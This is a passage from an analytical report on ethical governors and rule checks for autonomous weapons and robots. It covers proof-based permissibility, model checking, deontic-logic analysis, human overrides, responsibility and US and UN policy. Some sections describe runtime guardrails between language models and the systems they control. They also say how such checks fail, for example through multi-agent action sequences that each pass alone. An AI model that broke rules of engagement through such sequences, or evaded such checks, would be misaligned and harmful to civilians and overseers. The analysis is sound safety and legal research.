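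The case studies also did not test perception. Dennis and Fisher point out that the studies assumed accurate discrimination and supplied the necessary information up front, so the governor was never tested with farmers whom the camera had classified as soldiers. The group invented the weapon data, so the simulated casualties are not evidence of what a real bomb would do.

Arkin's group reported no error rates, and two successes are too few to estimate one. A governor that failed in half of all situations would still pass two randomly chosen tests a quarter of the time. A tester would need about 3,000 successes in a row, in independent situations typical of the governor's missions, to be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 situations. The group wanted to find out whether the governor was feasible, and two scenarios were a reasonable start, but they are not evidence for Arkin's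 hypothesis that robots can behave more ethically than soldiers.

Dennis and Fisher describe a version of the governor for Parkinson's patients and their caregivers. It still turns observations, such as a raised voice, into logical statements, but a rule-based system then selects a remark or a gesture instead of checking against constraints. This suggests that keeping perception separate from the rules is useful outside war. It provides little evidence about the two-set test, because the new system has to start helpful actions rather than block harmful ones.

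### Acting only on a proof

Testing more scenarios would help, but a robot can pass every test and still fail in the next situation. Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) therefore proposed in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* that a robot should act only if it can prove that the action is permissible.

People first choose a code of ethics and translate it into a deontic logic. Call the resulting formulas C. They add general truths about the world, G, and facts about the robot's surroundings, D, such as a hospital's floor plan. With ⊢ for "proves", the robot may perform action a only if

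C ∪ G ∪ D ⊢ P(a).

The governor's task is easier than a theorem prover's because it only has to evaluate a fixed list of conditions, while a prover has to find a chain of reasoning, which can take a long time. If the software can't reach a verdict, the robot suspends its behaviour while people resolve the question. Bringsjord and colleagues chose a style of proof that resembles ordinary argument so that these people can follow it. They expected no more than about four million formulas, which they thought provers could already handle quickly enough.

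The two approaches also treat missing information differently. If a hospital is missing from the map, the governor may let the attack pass. A robot that must prove the attack permissible would have to prove that the weapon will hit no hospital. It could not prove this from the map unless somebody had added the assumption that the map is complete.

Bringsjord and colleagues illustrate their method with two robots in an intensive care unit. One robot looks after a patient on life support, whose organs could save five other people. The other gives a second patient an expensive painkiller. There are four candidate codes, and the software has to determine which of them guarantees that both patients get proper care:

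| Code | Life support | Painkiller | Can the software prove the best outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | The robot must end it | No rule | No |
| O | No rule | The robot must not delay it | No |
| J* | The robot must end it | The robot must delay it | No |
| O* | The robot must not end it | The robot must not delay it | Yes |

Code O fails even though it requires nothing harmful, because it leaves the first robot free to end the life support.

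The result assumes that the robots do what the code obliges them to do and that people have labelled the outcomes correctly. If a manager had labelled the first patient's death and the second's suffering as the best outcome, the same software would have proved that J* achieves it.

A weapon that worked this way would probably be safer than the governor when information is missing, but it would also fire less often. Bringsjord and colleagues accept that their method can't help if people can't formulate a code for the robot's situation, and they strongly recommend keeping robots out of such situations when lives are at stake.

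### Checking orders before a mission

Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School, a US Navy university in California, did much of the checking before the vehicle left. In *Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles*, Brutzman, Davis and colleagues (2013) argue that a robot can behave ethically in useful ways without human-like judgement, as long as people can understand its orders and test them exhaustively.

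*Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2022) describes a mission as a finite state machine, a list of states with rules for moving between them. Each state is a goal, such as searching an area. A goal can end in three ways: success, final failure, or the vehicle detecting that continuing would breach a constraint. A mission with at most five goals in a row therefore has at most 3⁵ = 243 possible courses, few enough for people to check every one before they approve the orders.

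For example, an underwater vehicle might be following an enemy submarine that escapes into a marine preserve, where the vehicle is not allowed to go. The software then either aborts the mission or refers the decision to a human commander.

The group's Mission Execution Ontology checks the orders automatically. An ontology is a formal vocabulary that defines kinds of things and how they can be related, in this case missions, goals, vehicles and constraints. The software can check that the chosen vehicle can complete its goals, that it would not break a constraint in any possible course of the mission, and that at least one course might succeed. The last check catches worthless orders that keep the vehicle from breaking a constraint only by forbidding everything.

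All of this depends on a relation called canIdentify, which records that a vehicle can recognise when it is about to breach a particular constraint. If someone records that a vehicle can recognise a dive boat but its sonar can't, the orders will still pass. Brutzman and colleagues acknowledge that they assume this ability, and that people must describe, outside the model, the signs of an imminent breach.

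The ontology's language, OWL, also causes problems. It allows for unknown facts, so a rule meant to limit the model can add facts to it instead. If every mission must have a human supervisor and nobody has named one, the software may infer that an unnamed supervisor exists instead of reporting the omission. It may also conclude that two things with different names are the same. The researchers were exploring another tool to avoid these problems.

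The group's earlier work on robot control included sea trials. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems* presents simulations of key scenarios as part of a study of four maritime missions. The sea is a relatively easy place to start because, as Brutzman and colleagues note, there are few civilians under water and charts show most of what is on the seabed. Even there, the ontology can only confirm that the orders contain no logical or legal contradictions. *Ethical Mission Definition and Execution for Maritime Robots Under Human Supervision* also calls for thorough simulation, testing and certification.

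### Searching every state

Model checking searches every state that a model of a system can reach. An engineer states a property that should always hold, and the software looks for a state or sequence of states that violates it. If it finds one, it can usually show the steps that led to it.

Model checking could have caught the missing branch in the governor's 2009 algorithm. Checking that the aircraft never fires when no combination of weapon and release position is acceptable would have exposed the faulty path.

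Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, applied the method to the Bristol consequence engine, which simulates a robot's possible actions and selects the least harmful. They gave the engine four abstract actions. Each could have any combination of four outcomes: the human falls into a hole, the robot falls in, the human is in a collision, or the robot is. That makes 2⁴ = 16 combinations for each action and 16⁴ = 65,536 for all four, and the checker covered every one. One of the properties they verified was

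□[Sel(a₁) ∧ H(a₁) → H(a₂) ∧ H(a₃) ∧ H(a₄)],

where □ means "always", Sel(a) means that the engine selects action a, and H(a) means that it predicts the human will fall if the robot does a. In other words, the engine selects an action that it expects to put the human in the hole only if it expects the same of every other action.

The proof is much stronger evidence about the engine's choices than a few successful runs. But H(a) is only a prediction, so if the simulator wrongly predicts that the human will stop at the edge, the engine can satisfy the property while the human falls in. The proof also can't show that harm to humans matters more than harm to the robot, because the researchers chose that ranking beforehand. And they had to rewrite the engine in Java for the checker, so they did not verify the program that had run on the real robots.

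A second model shows that a correct proof may do little to protect the people involved. Dennis and colleagues put a robot and two humans on a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. At each step, each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The checker confirmed that a human never fell in if the robot believed that the human was in danger and that it could reach them by a safe path. Yet the second human fell in 71.9% of the time.

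Both results are correct. The robot's first move always took it to the far corner, the closest it could safely get to its goal. By the time the second human was in danger, the hole lay between that human and the robot, so the robot had no safe path and the proven property didn't apply.

In the model, the first human never fell, so the robot always saved at least one of the two. In the earlier laboratory experiments, where small robots played the humans, the rescuing robot saved at least one in only about 58% of runs and both in 9%. Dennis and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the model's crude grid, which let the robot reach any square in a single step.

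A checker can also examine a program directly instead of a separate model of it. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends a tool that checks the robot's actual code before the robot runs it, so that checking doesn't slow the robot down. But exhaustive checks of a program are typically much slower than checks of a model, according to *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013).

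Even a proof about the real program covers only the information the program has been given. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, verified that their agent chooses the most ethical plan available "to the best of its beliefs". An engineer could probably prove something similar for the governor, that it never permits an attack while the conditions of an active prohibition are true on the blackboard. The proof would still hold if the bomb was about to hit a hospital that was missing from the blackboard.

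### Finding faults in the rules

A proof can't show that a set of rules is right until somebody specifies what "right" means. Dennis and Fisher (2024) argue in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* that asking the people affected what they value may not be enough either. But people can use logic to find consequences that whoever wrote the rules didn't notice, and then decide whether to accept them.

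Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020), in *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, tried to translate Intel's six driving rules into deontic logic. Two of the rules, including "Be careful of areas with limited visibility", were too vague to translate.

Another rule is that drivers give right of way and never take it. Let p mean that a car proceeds and g that all the other cars have given way to it. A natural translation obliges the car to ensure

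¬p ∨ g,

so either it doesn't proceed or the others have given way. Now suppose that the car skids on a wet road and can't help proceeding. Since ¬p is impossible, the logic turns the duty into a duty to ensure g. The car must make every other driver give way, although it has no control over them. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas rewrote the formula to avoid this.

They also derived the result that the rules let a car help cause an accident. Let D(x) mean that the car deliberately brings about x when it could have avoided doing so. To refrain from x is then D(¬D(x)). Under Intel's proposal, a car is responsible only for avoiding accidents between itself and others. Let x be an accident between two other cars. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas interpret the proposal as allowing the car to refrain from refraining, which is

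D(¬D(¬D(x))).

In the logic they use, this is equivalent to D(x), so the car may bring about the accident. For example, it could brake repeatedly until the car behind it brakes and a third car hits the second.

Intel could dispute this interpretation of its proposal, but it would then have to state more precisely what a car owes to other drivers.

The same kind of analysis would be useful for a weapon. A lawyer could ask whether the governor's rules ever allow an attack when a hospital's patients are inside the bomb's casualty radius. Software could search for such a case, but only if the lawyer thought to ask and the model included the casualty radius as well as the damage to buildings.

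### Rule checks for language models

In many newer systems, a large language model proposes the actions. Such models are hard to verify, so designers often put a separate check between the model and whatever it controls, much as Arkin put the governor between the controller and the weapons.

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025) describes one such check, RoboGuard. It applies general rules such as "avoid humans" to the objects and areas around the robot and writes the resulting rules in temporal logic, which can specify the order of events as well as what is true now. It then repairs any plan that breaks these rules, changing as little as possible. The survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) reports that RoboGuard reduced unsafe executions from over 90% to under 2.5%.

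That is a large improvement, but a failure rate just under 2.5% would still let through about one dangerous plan in 40. RoboGuard also relies on a trusted language model of its own, and if that model misinterprets a rule, the logic may enforce the misinterpreted version.

The number of unlawful attacks that got past a similar check on a weapon would depend on how many the language model proposed. If the check missed 2.5% of them, about 25 would get through if the model proposed 1,000, and about one if it proposed 40. The models themselves are therefore worth testing. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) sets out a benchmark that compares their simulated targeting decisions with the laws of war and with thresholds for civilian casualties drawn from US military practice.

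Some recent designs add kinds of rules that the governor lacked. Joshi and Finin (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, propose AgenticRei, which checks software agents against prohibitions and permissions. It also tracks their obligations, can waive an obligation in specified circumstances, and has rules for resolving conflicts. A logic engine outside the language model does the checking, so the model's output can't override a rule. However, a badly written waiver or conflict-resolution rule could undo a sound rule.

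Another design, FORGE, from *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), can trace how an event depends on earlier ones, even across several agents. A rule could then block an action because of information that had passed through three other agents. The governor's rules can do this only if a programmer anticipates the pattern.

The US Defense Department's Thunderforge programme uses agents based on language models to help plan campaigns and allocate resources. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&amp;V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) observes that such agents rarely break the rules of engagement or targeting law through a single action. Whether they comply can depend on where things are, what happened earlier and what a message means. For example, one agent might remove an old no-fire area from a map and another might later approve a target there,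 and each step could pass a check that examined it alone.

*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a "legal interlock" that would apply the rules of engagement and the commander's intent before the system acts. In physical systems, hardware would also enforce them. For some kinds of attack, several officers would each have a separately administered interlock, and all of them would have to allow the attack. The paper illustrates the hardware with an exercise involving a search-and-rescue drone, but the exercise is fictional and does not test the design.

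Requiring several interlocks to agree protects against a fault in any one of them. If each of three interlocks wrongly allowed 1% of unlawful attacks, and their errors were independent, one unlawful attack in a million would pass all three. If they all relied on the same outdated map, one in a hundred could pass.

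## Human overrides and responsibility for the verdict

People take part in the governor's decisions before a mission, when they accept its rules, and during the mission, when they can reverse a verdict. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, describes a component called the responsibility advisor, which manages both kinds of involvement.

### Accepting the rules before a mission

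Arkin's group built part of the advisor into MissionLab. It takes the operator through five steps:

1. The operator enters his name, military ID number and the date of his latest training, and the software checks them with a server that stands in for the military's information network.
2. He picks a mission from a list that his commander has already authorised.
3. The software displays the mission's obligating constraints one at a time in plain language, each followed by news reports of similar events and the laws of war that applied to them. He must accept every constraint.
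4. It displays any prohibitions that are new or different since his training, and he must accept these too.
5. He types his name to take responsibility for the mission, and the advisor passes the rules to the governor.

The design also assigns responsibility to the officer who writes the rules of engagement and to whoever translates them into code.

To test the advisor, one of the experimenters logged in as if he knew nothing about the system. One of his two missions was the funeral in the cemetery, which the group based on a real decision by American forces in 2006 not to bomb a Taliban funeral. The advisor correctly displayed that he was obliged to fire on the enemy and prohibited from firing near cultural property. The other mission came from video of an Apache helicopter crew who shot three men planting a bomb and were then told to kill the wounded survivor. For this mission, the advisor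 displayed the rules on prisoners.

This showed that the right rules appeared on the screen. The group was still running experiments on whether people who saw the rules followed them more often.

An operator who flies 200 missions a year with the same five obligating constraints will click "next" 1,000 times, and he will probably stop reading the screens long before that. The advisor also can't display a rule that nobody wrote, so an operator could read every screen carefully before accepting it and still not learn that a prohibition is missing.

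### Stopping an attack and allowing one

During the mission, people can override the governor in either direction.

| Governor's verdict | Override? | Final result | Who must agree to the override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | No | The weapon can't fire | |
| Hold fire | Yes | The weapon can fire | Two people |
| Fire | No | The weapon can fire | |
| Fire | Yes | The weapon can't fire | One person |

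Stopping an attack works like an emergency stop. The operator can do it at once from his console, without reading an explanation first.

Overriding the governor to allow a blocked attack is deliberately slow. Two people, ideally the operator and his immediate superior, must each send a coded authorisation. The software lists every prohibition the attack would break and explains why, and the operator must tick off each one. It also warns him if no obligating constraint requires the attack. Once the override takes effect, the system automatically notifies military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues expect people who know this to think harder before overriding the governor.

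The published design is flawed, however, because it combines the verdict and the override with "exclusive or", so an override reverses whatever the governor decides. Suppose the operator stops an attack on a convoy on an open road, and the convoy then parks beside a church. The governor's verdict changes from "fire" to "hold fire", but if the override is still on, it reverses the new verdict and the weapon can fire. The operator has then single-handedly allowed an attack that should have needed two people.

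Separate switches would prevent this. Let G mean that the governor permits the attack, A that two people have authorised it, and S that somebody has pressed stop. The weapon may fire only if

(G ∨ A) ∧ ¬S.

Pressing stop then always stops the attack. The authorisation A should also expire after one attack, or it would cover the next target.

### Whether a prohibition is still inviolable

Two officers can make the robot fire on a hospital, even though Arkin's group calls the prohibitions inviolable and the paper on the advisor gives "an unequivocal yes" to the question of whether a robot should refuse an unethical order.

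The two positions are compatible if "inviolable" describes only what the software can do by itself. People can still bypass its test. Arkin and colleagues write that when a person overrides the software, the machine stops being an autonomous robot and becomes an extension of the soldier, and whoever overrode it takes all the responsibility.

They base this on Walzer, who thought that a leader might override the laws of war when catastrophe was imminent, but that the victims would keep their rights and the leader would bear the guilt. Arkin and colleagues want the robot to obey the law whatever the consequences, and would leave any exception to humans. The law permits less than Walzer did, and officers who destroyed a protected hospital to save a town could face trial.

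Arkin and colleagues generally advise against using this override and suggest that it may be wise to leave it out, so that the system could err only by not firing. Whether to leave it out depends on the prohibition. An officer who drew a mission boundary can legitimately move it. A commander may have a lawful reason to override the flat ban on attacking hospitals if the enemy has misused one and ignored a warning, but nobody ever has a lawful reason to override a ban on shooting prisoners. The designers could add a field to each constraint record that specifies whether people may override the rule, and allow no override for prohibitions like the last one.

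### Arkin's and Sparrow's arguments about responsibility

Arkin required an obligation for every attack partly to make responsibility easier to assign. Every obligating constraint has an author, a programmer who encoded it, and an operator who accepted it. After an attack, an investigator can look up which constraint required it and find these people. The investigator can also inspect the assertions on which the robot acted, which is impossible with a soldier's beliefs. Arkin and colleagues conclude that the people who designed, deployed and commanded the robot are responsible. The record of constraints and assertions would be equally useful if the rules were called permissions, provided that each had a named author.

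The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what a fully autonomous weapon does. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for wrongful deaths in it.
2. It is unfair to blame the programmers for choices the weapon makes on the basis of its own experience, especially if they warned the buyer about its limits.
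3. It is unfair to blame the commander for choices that he neither made nor could predict.
4. Blaming the machine is pointless, because nothing anyone did to it would be a punishment.
5. So nobody can fairly be blamed, and it is wrong to use the weapon.

Arkin and colleagues agree with the first premise but think the problem can be solved. They point out that cruise missiles and ships' defensive guns already apply lethal force with some autonomy, and that people don't generally consider these weapons unethical. They add that Sparrow overlooked the possibility of building the laws of war into the weapon, and that the advisor makes people accept responsibility explicitly. But they concede that it would be naive to expect the advisor to solve every problem of this kind.

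The signature is the weakest part of this reply. It obliges the operator to explain what happened, but Sparrow's argument is about whether blame is fair. A lieutenant whose superior tells him to sign for software he can't examine gains no control over the weapon by signing.

The built-in rules are a better reply to Sparrow, because his second and third premises depend on the weapon being unpredictable. The governor always reaches the same verdict from the same rules and assertions, so a commander who approved the rule "enemy convoys must be engaged" can't claim that an attack on a convoy was unforeseeable.

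Andreas Matthias, who described a "responsibility gap" in 2004, argued that operators can't predict the behaviour of a machine that learns. Arkin and colleagues therefore kept neural networks and similar methods out of the ethical components and allowed no learned changes to the rules during a mission. But these restrictions don't cover perception, and the software that recognises targets may well be a neural network.

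### A sound rule and a mistaken sensor

Suppose an aircraft has orders to attack enemy tanks inside a kill zone. The prohibitions are complete and the map is up to date. The camera's classifier mistakes an excavator for a tank with a certainty of 0.97, above the threshold of 0.95. This triggers the rule about tanks but no prohibition, so the aircraft fires and kills the driver, a civilian repairing a drain.

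Arkin relies on the log, but it leads most directly to the person who wrote the rule about tanks. He doesn't deserve blame, because his rule was lawful and didn't call for attacks on excavators.

The operator could have stopped the attack if he had a video link and enough time. If he watched the excavator dig for a minute and did nothing, he is at fault. If the aircraft was out of contact, his only connection to the death is the name he typed before take-off.

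The commander chose to send this weapon to this place. If he knew repair crews were working there, or never asked whether anyone had tested the classifier on construction machinery, he was at least careless. He would probably not be guilty of a war crime, because the crime of attacking civilians requires intent and he believed the weapon would attack tanks. A commander can also be liable for failing to prevent crimes by his subordinates, but a machine can't commit a crime. A national military court might still convict him of neglecting his duty.

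The manufacturer is at fault if it concealed bad test results or exaggerated the classifier's accuracy. Suing it could be difficult, because in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) the US Supreme Court gave military suppliers a defence if they followed reasonably precise, government-approved specifications and warned the government of the dangers they knew about.

If none of these people was careless, the state should answer for the death. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts of its armed forces and liable for compensation if it breaks the rules. Even if the attack broke no rule, the state can pay the driver's family voluntarily. No individual would deserve punishment, but neither would a careful pilot who made the same mistake. If Sparrow required a guilty person for every wrongful death, he would also have to condemn wars fought entirely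 by people.

Sparrow's argument is stronger when no competent pilot would make the mistake. If a pilot bombs a bright yellow excavator in clear weather, a court can ask why he thought it was a tank and punish him if he was reckless. A classifier can make the same mistake even when everyone involved did their job properly. The governor doesn't solve this problem, because its rules apply only after the classifier has identified the target.

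The army could narrow the gap by making a named person answer for the error rate. Suppose tests show that the classifier mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a tank, and the aircraft will see 2,000 civilian vehicles during a campaign. The officer who approves its use can expect about two such mistakes, although he can't predict which vehicles they will involve. It would be fair to blame him for accepting too high a rate, or for not asking what it was. Arkin and colleagues wanted the advisor to explain how the weapon determines who is a combatant, but the advisor's five steps don't include a measured error rate. A sixth step could display the rate and the test conditions, and require a senior officer to accept them.

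The wording of the rules can also settle some disputes about responsibility. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. The tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones hunt them individually and break the laws of war, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible. With a governor, this would depend on how the obligating constraint is worded. A rule about "tanks in this valley" covers the scattered tanks, so its author approved attacks on them, whereas under a rule about "tanks in formation" the drones would hold their fire.

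### What the United States requires

The main US policy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) quotes a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term. According to Just Security, the standard has no agreed definition and doesn't require operators to be in constant control. People could therefore exercise some of this judgment in advance, for example when they write the obligating constraints.

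Under the directive, the aircraft in Arkin's simulation would count as an autonomous weapon. A weapon is semi-autonomous only if an operator selects the individual targets or a specific group of targets, and a general class such as "enemy convoys" doesn't qualify. Three senior officials would have to approve the aircraft before formal development and three again before it entered service, unless the Deputy Secretary of Defense waived the requirement for an urgent military need. Some supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles are exempt from this review.

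The directive neither requires nor rules out a built-in rule check like the governor. It requires a weapon to complete its attacks within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended, and otherwise to stop or ask an operator. A governor could enforce such limits, and its log would help meet the requirement that the relevant staff can audit the technology. The weapon would still need realistic tests, a legal review and any required senior approvals.

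The Department of Defense directive treats the two overrides differently. Weapons it classes as "operator-supervised" must let people stop an attack before it causes unacceptable damage, but not every autonomous weapon has to be in this class. The directive has no procedure for overriding a built-in prohibition, and people who authorise or operate a weapon must follow the law of war in any case.

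This policy may soon change or may already have changed. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an updated directive within 90 days. The memorandum is dated 5 June, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), so the deadline was 3 September. It is unclear whether the department has issued the update.

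Other recent documents differ on the human's role. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would put the human-judgement standard into law and add "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a revised targeting doctrine from April 2026 under which AI could start actions while humans monitor them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

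### What the UN talks have produced

The UN talks haven't yet produced a rule that could require a governor. In November 2026, the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and left open whether it will be binding. About 100 states wanted binding rules soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, and seven of them, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed formal negotiations. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) explains that the convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any member can block a proposal.

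Supporters of a treaty have more votes in the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough. Anews reports that 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in one of its committees the month before.

A governor could enforce some of the measures under discussion. In its 2023 report, the expert group called for limits, where necessary, on the targets a weapon can attack and on where and for how long it operates. Programmers could write these limits as prohibitions, or as conditions in the obligating constraints.

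The ICRC wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and restrict the rest. Under it, a rule that called for attacking musters of enemy troops would be illegal however many prohibitions accompanied it. A rule that called only for attacking tanks might still be allowed, even though tanks have crews, if the treaty treated the vehicle as the target.
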